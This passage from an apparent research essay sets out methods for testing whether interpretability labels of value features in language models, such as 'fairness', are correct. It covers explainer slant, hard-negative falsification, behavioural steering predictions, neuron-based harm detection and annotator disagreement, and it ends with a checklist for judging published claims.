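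Crossing tests the scoring step, and it also tests the summary if people and different models sort the finished labels into categories. The human work takes much more effort than the model runs. If five people each judge 20 texts for 100 features, at 20 seconds per text, they will spend about 56 hours in total. The study still won't detect mistakes that the models and the people all share.

### Slanting the explainer on purpose

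A team can measure how much the explainer's moral views affect its labels by changing those views and keeping everything else the same. The team might have the explainer label 200 value features and 200 plain ones, such as features for place names, under three sets of instructions. One is neutral, one tells the explainer to treat fairness as equal shares, and one tells it to treat fairness as reward for merit. People who don't know which instructions produced which labels then compare each feature's labels in pairs and judge whether they mean the same thing.

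Labels also change for reasons unrelated to the slant, so the team should run the neutral instructions twice. Suppose 12% of the value labels change between the two neutral runs and 40% change under a slant. The slant then accounts for about 28 percentage points. If it accounts for only 2 points among the plain labels, the problem is specific to values. A baseline with reworded neutral instructions would also help, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question changed activation oracles' evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction.

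The scores of the changed labels matter more than how many labels changed. If "equal shares" and "reward for merit" score equally well on the same feature, the test texts don't distinguish them, and the published label depends on who wrote it. The team should then add texts for which the two labels predict different activations. If one label scores much better on these, the team can use the activations to correct the explainer's slant.

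Finding few changes would be reassuring only if the slant had worked. The team can check this by asking the slanted explainer to judge some difficult cases directly, such as whether the best salesperson should get the largest bonus. If its answers are the same as without the slant, the instruction probably had no effect.

The same test works for summaries. If a neutral explainer counts 300 harm features and slanted explainers count between 180 and 340, the team should report the range.

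This test is the easiest to run, because it mostly requires running the explainer a few more times. It measures how views influence the labels and summaries, but only the views the team thought to try, and an instruction may affect a model less than its training data does. Training can also remove some biases and keep others, as the Carthage experiment suggested for natural language autoencoders, so teams that train a verbalizer should slant its training data as well as its prompt.

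### Trying to prove the label wrong

A label is easier to test if researchers write down what it predicts before looking at new results. Otherwise, almost any activation can seem to fit a word as flexible as "fairness".

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) looked for sentences that resemble a feature's activating texts but don't activate it. These hard negatives were better at proving labels wrong, and they exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad. They also split each label into components and revised it through a branching series of attempts. Splitting a value label this way would make it clearer which part had failed, such as the subject of pay or the idea of equal shares.

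In a later study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied falsification to "reasoning" features, which fire more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activation. They then added a few of the words that most activate each feature to ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active.

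That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In their three main models, between 23% and 66% of features had a large effect. That still casts doubt on many of the labels. A feature that responds to "wait" or "let us" can separate solutions from web pages without representing reasoning.

Gemini 3 Pro then tested 248 of the features that had passed by writing possible counterexamples. It proposed a pattern that each feature might detect, wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and rewrote reasoning texts to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A rewritten reasoning text counted against the feature if it produced less than a twentieth of that highest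 activation. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The count of zero genuine features would be more informative if a feature already known to be genuine had passed the same test. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and perhaps few features of any kind could pass such a test. Gemini also judged which texts contained reasoning and made the final classification, although the target's activations determined whether a counterexample worked.

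The team could apply this method to a "fairness" feature by inserting "unfair", "rights" and "deserve" into weather reports. It could also rewrite complaints without the moral vocabulary, for instance by saying that one nurse has worked every Friday night since March while the others have worked none. People should confirm which texts are about fairness, because otherwise the model's own concept of fairness would re-enter the study at this step.

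### Predicting decisions

The next prediction should be about what the target does. Suppose one worker made 70% of the sales, another made 30%, and the target normally splits the bonus 60/40. The possible labels for a feature predict different results when the team increases its activity:

| Label | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | The split moves toward 50/50 |
| Reward for sales | The split moves toward 70/30 |
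| Discussion of fairness | The text mentions fairness more, but the split stays the same |

The team can read the amounts directly from the answers, so no model has to judge whether the split is fair. For other values, the team might record whether the target deleted a file, disclosed a mistake or sent a message to the right person. It should also repeat the test with random directions of the same strength, and vary the situation to find out why the split changed.

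If a study tests many labels, some wrong ones will pass by chance. Suppose 20 of 200 labels correctly predict an effect, and the test detects 80% of real effects with a 5% false-positive rate. About 16 correct labels and 9 wrong ones will pass, so about 36% of the passing labels will be wrong.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* introduced a way to limit this share. The method repeatedly compares the model's results with a feature switched on and off, and turns the evidence into an e-value. When the feature has no effect, the e-value averages at most 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The method remains valid even if the features' results are related to one another, and no matter when researchers stop collecting data. It tests whether a feature affects an outcome, so the team still has to choose an outcome that fits the label.

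Hard negatives and behavioural predictions help with the choice of texts and the score, and they provide the only direct evidence here about dispositions. They take more work than ordinary scoring, and running experiments on each feature cost Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. A team could afford that for the features it wants to make claims about, but not for millions of features.

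### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

Shone and Dunlap tried a more practical test in November 2026. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose open-model neurons that seemed likely to detect harmful text. The choice depended on the passages that activated each neuron, its automatically generated description and a readout of what it adds to the model's output. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

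The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is evidence that the information used to choose them was about more than particular words. It doesn't show that the descriptions alone would have been enough, because the selection also used the passages and the output readouts.

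A neuron's automatic description can leave out information that matters. In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of one of the Gospels. Its automatic description doesn't mention John.

This kind of detection test can break the circularity if people decide which texts are harmful. If Claude chooses neurons that match its own idea of harm, those neurons will score badly wherever people disagree with Claude. The test loses much of this advantage if another language model labels the texts. In either case, a neuron that detects harmful text represents at most the value concept of harm, which a model needs both to refuse harmful requests and to write them.

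### When people disagree

Human labellers have values too. If a team replaces a model's idea of fairness with a majority vote of five people, the result depends on those five people. Their disagreements can still be useful data if the team keeps them.

In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied individual crowdworkers' answers behind the Touché collection, which also supplied most of the arguments for *Steering Geometry*. One argument says that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One crowdworker connected it with universalism, and another with achievement and personal security. Both readings are reasonable, but a single final label would leave out at least one of them.

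The researchers chose eight common values and the four annotators, out of 39, who had labelled the most arguments in common. They trained models to predict which arguments these people would disagree about. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained directly on this task had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the disputed arguments without flagging many undisputed ones. Predicting each person's labels separately and then comparing them worked worse than guessing, with a best score of 0.36.

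A team could use the direct method to decide which texts need more labellers. But all the labellers in the study had a Western background, so a text they agree about might still divide people elsewhere. Recruiting labellers with different moral views therefore matters more than recruiting many similar ones.

The team should then score the label separately for each group. Suppose a "fairness" feature matches the judgements of people who favour equal shares 85% of the time, and of people who favour reward for merit 60% of the time. These scores suggest that the feature tracks the first group's idea of fairness quite well, and that "equal shares" would be a better label. The average, 72.5%, would hide this and make the label look mediocre. If the feature matches neither group's judgements, disagreement between the groups is less likely to explain the low score.

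The team only has to report whose judgements about fairness the feature follows, without deciding which group is right. If the feature matches the groups' judgements equally well, or there are too few disputed texts to tell which group it follows, the label should remain broad and the report should include the disagreement.

### A checklist for judging a published claim

1. Which claim are the researchers making? Activating texts can support a value concept, but a claim about how the model acts needs evidence from its decisions.
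2. Who chose or wrote the texts? If a language model did, look for a test on texts that people wrote for another purpose.
3. Could the scorer have passed a tempting wrong label? The test should include hard negatives, and people should have checked the difficult ones.
4. How well do random models, random directions and labels from other value features score? Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.
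5. Do the scores hold up when different models write and test the labels, and when people test them? A second model from another company isn't enough by itself.
6. Do the labels change when the explainer gets a different moral slant, and can the test tell which version is better?
7. If the explanation came from a verbalizer, what does the same verbalizer answer without the activations, or with another model's?
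8. Has the method found a planted value that the explainer wouldn't have guessed, and how often does it report one in a model that has none?
9. Did the researchers write their predictions before the test, and how many features did they try before finding the ones they published?
10. Where people disagreed about a value, did the researchers report whose judgements the feature matched?
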